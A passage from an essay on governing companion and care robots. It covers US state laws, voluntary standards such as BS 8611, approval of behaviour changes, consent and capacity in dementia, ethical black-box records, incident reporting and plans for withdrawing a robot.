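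Wu writes about conversational systems for mental health, but the second mismatch also applies to robots. A widow may be sociable and independent when ElliQ arrives and rely on it for most of her conversation a year later. An assessment made before the sale could not have identified her as vulnerable. Wu's remedy seems less certain to help. To find out whether she was in serious need, the company would have to watch her closely, and a cautious company might then call her daughter whenever she sounded sad. Unless a duty of care included respect for her wish to be left alone, it would give companies a reason to override that wish.

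### American laws and the robots they reach

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but several states regulate AI companions. New York's law applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking. They must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and every three hours if it continues. The definition doesn't mention screens or apps, and it seems to cover ElliQ, a companion robot that New York's office for the aging has given to residents.

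California's law is similar, and neither state's law would cover a robot cat that only purrs. One of California's exceptions shows that the legislature had devices in mind. It exempts a stand-alone voice assistant only if the device doesn't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to provoke emotion. The exemption therefore covers a smart speaker that sets timers, but probably not a robot that asks about someone's cat. For users known to be minors, the law requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue.

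These laws respond mainly to chatbots and suicide, so they barely cover a robot that keeps reminding an older woman to take her pills. In 2025, Illinois instead restricted AI in therapy. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administration, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. A robot that uses a language model to lead patients through cognitive behavioural therapy would break this law. One that a therapist operates by remote control, like the NAO in the Dutch autism trial, might not count as AI. That distinction is strange if the remote-controlled robot is the more persuasive of the two, but at least a professional is responsible for everything it does.

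Much of the regulation of toys comes from the older federal law on children's online privacy, which requires parental consent before a company collects personal data online from children under 13. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission used it against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, whose app had let another company collect children's locations. The law does not regulate what a toy may tell a child. In January 2026, Steve Padilla, the senator behind California's companion law, introduced a bill to ban the sale of toys with companion chatbots for four years. A ban would give researchers time to study such toys, but the research would be harder because families could not buy them.

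Courts may fill some of the gaps. Duan's team at Han Kun describe a Florida case in which the judge let product liability claims about the design of a companion chatbot app go ahead. Similar claims about a robot's design should be easier to make, because a robot is plainly a product.

### Voluntary standards

Standards are more specific than most laws, but companies can usually ignore them unless a law or a contract requires them. Four are particularly relevant to social robots in care:

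| Standard | Main purpose | Deception and dependence | Adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Preventing injuries from personal care robots | Lists mental stress as a hazard, but sets no limits on simulated affection | Designers must reduce the risk from wrong autonomous decisions |
| BS 8611 (2016, revised 2023) | Finding and reducing ethical hazards | Names deception, unnecessary human likeness and addiction to robots | Names the hazard of a learning system that exceeds its remit |
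| IEC 63310 (2025) | Testing how well assisted-living robots perform at home | Largely outside its purpose | Concerned with function more than with whose wishes the robot follows |
| IEEE 7014 (2024) | Ethical design of systems that detect or imitate emotion | Asks developers to examine the effects of simulated empathy | Covers systems that change their response to suit a person's apparent feelings |

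A robot could meet ISO 13482 by avoiding collisions and still tell a resident every evening that it will be sad without her. BS 8611 would at least make its designers record this as a hazard and explain how they had addressed it. But BS 8611 is guidance, and two honest teams could reach different conclusions about how much human likeness is unnecessary. None of the four sets numerical limits, such as how many times a robot may prompt someone after a refusal.

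Large buyers could make some of this guidance binding through their contracts. A city that orders a thousand care robots has bargaining power that a family buying one does not, so it can require the maker to assess the hazards in BS 8611, report updates in advance and keep the reminders working for a year if the company closes.

### Who approves a change

If Anna, who cares most about running her own life, refuses her blood-pressure pill, what her robot should do next depends on limits somebody set beforehand and on who may change them. Almost nothing in these laws settles the matter. A workable arrangement would let Anna approve anything easy to undo and involve a professional where a mistake could injure her.

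| Change to the robot | Who should approve it |
| --- | --- |
| Moving the reminder from eight to nine, within the hours her doctor allows | Anna, by telling the robot |
| Telling her daughter about missed pills | Anna, when a person asks her |
| Prompting her five times instead of three | Anna and her nurse together |
| Moving or lifting the noon limit on waiting | Her doctor, after talking to her |
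| Installing a new language model | The care provider, after seeing the maker's tests |

A person should ask Anna whether she wants her daughter to hear about her mornings. If the robot asks, Anna may agree to please it, or because she doesn't realise how often her daughter will hear about them. Her daughter could request this change, but shouldn't be able to make it alone from an app.

The last row is the hardest to carry out, because some companies update their software every few weeks and a care home can't examine every version. The home could instead keep a short set of test cases, including a refused pill, a request for privacy and a resident who wants to leave. The maker would run them before each update and report any change in the robot's responses. If the new version prompted Anna a fourth time, the home could delay the update.

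In a nursing home, staff can make these decisions with the resident at an existing care review. American nursing homes that receive Medicare or Medicaid money must reassess residents at least every three months and then revise their care plans, with the resident taking part as far as practicable. Staff could add a page on what the robot has changed since the last review and what Anna thinks of it. If Anna lives in her own home, there may be no such review. A named person still has to receive the robot's alerts and read them at set hours, because an alert sent on Friday night won't protect Anna if nobody opens it until Monday.

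### Asking again as capacity changes

English law presumes that Anna can decide for herself unless someone shows otherwise. A nurse who doubts that she can make a decision has to help her understand it before concluding that she can't, perhaps by coming back when she is more alert. Anna's daughter can't overrule her while she has capacity, even if Anna has given her a lasting power of attorney for health, because that power takes effect only once Anna lacks capacity.

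If Anna can't make this decision, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes, beliefs and values, consult people who care for her, and ask whether the decision can wait until she is better able to make it. The robot's user model could help, since it may contain things she said months ago, but the decision shouldn't be based on it alone.

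Anna could also prepare for that stage. A valid advance decision to refuse a treatment binds her doctors later, and they take a written statement of her other wishes into account when deciding what is in her best interests. She could write that she doesn't mind a robotic pet but never wants a machine to pretend to be her husband, or that it may remind her about meals but must not report on her visitors. Few people would think of writing this, so a memory clinic could suggest it.

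Someone who may forget having consented needs more than a signed form. The nursing researcher Jan Dewing developed a method called process consent for research with people who have dementia. The researcher learns how a person usually shows willingness or unease, asks for consent at the start, and keeps checking throughout. Care staff could do the same with a robot. If a resident usually turns her chair away when she has had enough, staff should tell the robot's operators to treat this as a request to stop, even if she says nothing. Children's capacity to consent mostly grows, so after a parent has consented for a six-year-old, someone should later ask the child what the robot may remember and who may read it.

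### What to record

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed, what it decided and what it did, so that investigators could find out why an accident happened. Five years later, they and two colleagues, one of them Anouk van Maris, published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots. For Anna's pill, an imaginary record might look like this:

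| Time | Record |
| --- | --- |
| 08:00 | Reminded Anna about the pill. She said no. |
| 08:01 | Asked why. She said it makes her dizzy. |
| 08:01 | Could wait, remind her again or tell the nurse. No limit ruled out waiting. Waited. |
| 10:00 | Reminded her again. She said no. |
| 10:01 | Asked whether it could tell the nurse. She agreed. |
| 10:02 | Sent the nurse her refusal and her reason. |
| 10:02 | Left her user model unchanged until the nurse replies. |

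The 08:01 entries make the record useful to Anna as well as to an investigator. Dizziness can be a side effect of blood-pressure medicine, so the nurse now has a reason to measure Anna's blood pressure and ring the doctor, who may lower the dose. Under English guidance on medicines in care homes, staff should already record why a resident refuses, if she will say, and the right to refuse is one of the basic principles of giving medicines.

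If Anna has capacity and decides to stop taking the pill, the doctor records her decision and lifts the noon limit, and the robot drops the reminder. If she lacks capacity, her care team might decide that someone should try again later in a different way. They should not have the robot hide the medicine or trick her into taking it. Giving medicine covertly requires a separate best-interests decision, which the robot can't make.

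Unlike an aircraft crash, dependence on a robot may build up over a year, so a recorder that kept only the last few hours would lose the evidence. If the robot uses a language model, the recorder can store the model's reply and stated reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the reply. Detailed logs also put at risk the privacy they are supposed to protect. Anna's log would include her refusals, her dizziness and her visitors' voices. One answer is to keep the full record sealed unless there is an incident, give the nurse a short summary, and delete both after a fixed time. Anna should be able to see the summary, and her daughter should need Anna's permission to see it.

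### Incidents too small for the law

European makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days and sooner after a death. Makers of consumer products must report accidents that seriously affect someone's health. These rules suit accidents such as a robot knocking someone over. They don't cover a resident who cries all afternoon because her robot cat seems hungry, or a man who stops going to lunch because his robot asks him to stay.

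Care providers could collect reports of such events themselves, with a much lower threshold. Staff would note when the robot upset someone, ignored a refusal, shared information with the wrong person or was hard to turn off. One resident crying may mean little, but the same complaint from six homes would suggest a problem with the robot's design. A shared register would work better than each home writing to the manufacturer, which has an interest in treating each complaint as an isolated case. Staff would also need to know that nobody would use the reports against them, or they would blame the resident's mood instead of reporting the robot.

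### Reminders that distress, and plans for withdrawal

A rule that protects most people can harm a few. Suppose Anna develops severe dementia and comes to believe that a small humanoid robot is a boy who visits her. A law or standard might require the robot to announce every few hours that it isn't human. She may not follow the announcement, or it may frighten her to hear the boy say something so odd. If she does understand, she may grieve for the boy each time. No trial has tested how people with dementia respond to such reminders over months, so this harm is not established, but it is a risk to check for.

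The rule could take a different form and still serve its purpose. China's planned standard would have robots keep indicating what they are, and a light or a clear label might satisfy that without interrupting anyone. Staff and relatives could get the full explanation. The robot would still answer truthfully if Anna asked whether it was alive, and it would never claim to be a boy. A care team could approve this quieter form for her, record the reason and review the decision after three months. The maker shouldn't turn it on for everyone over 80 or use it to keep customers from learning what they bought. New York's law currently requires its notice without an exception for dementia, so the legislature would have to add one.

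The robot will also leave at some point, because Anna wants it gone, her needs change, the funding ends or the company closes. A plan made before it arrives should cover each of these cases. If she is tired of it, staff can take it away that day. If she is attached to it, they might shorten its visits over several weeks, or let her keep the robot's body after the service ends, unless its silence would upset her more. Researchers who lend a robot for a trial should make the same plans before the first session, since symptoms came back in one trial when researchers took the robots away. Somebody should export what Anna wants to keep, such as stories she told the robot, and delete the rest.

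The robot's practical tasks need to be covered from the first morning without it. If only the robot reminded Anna to take her pill, the plan has to name the person who will remind her instead, and that person should know about the dizziness.
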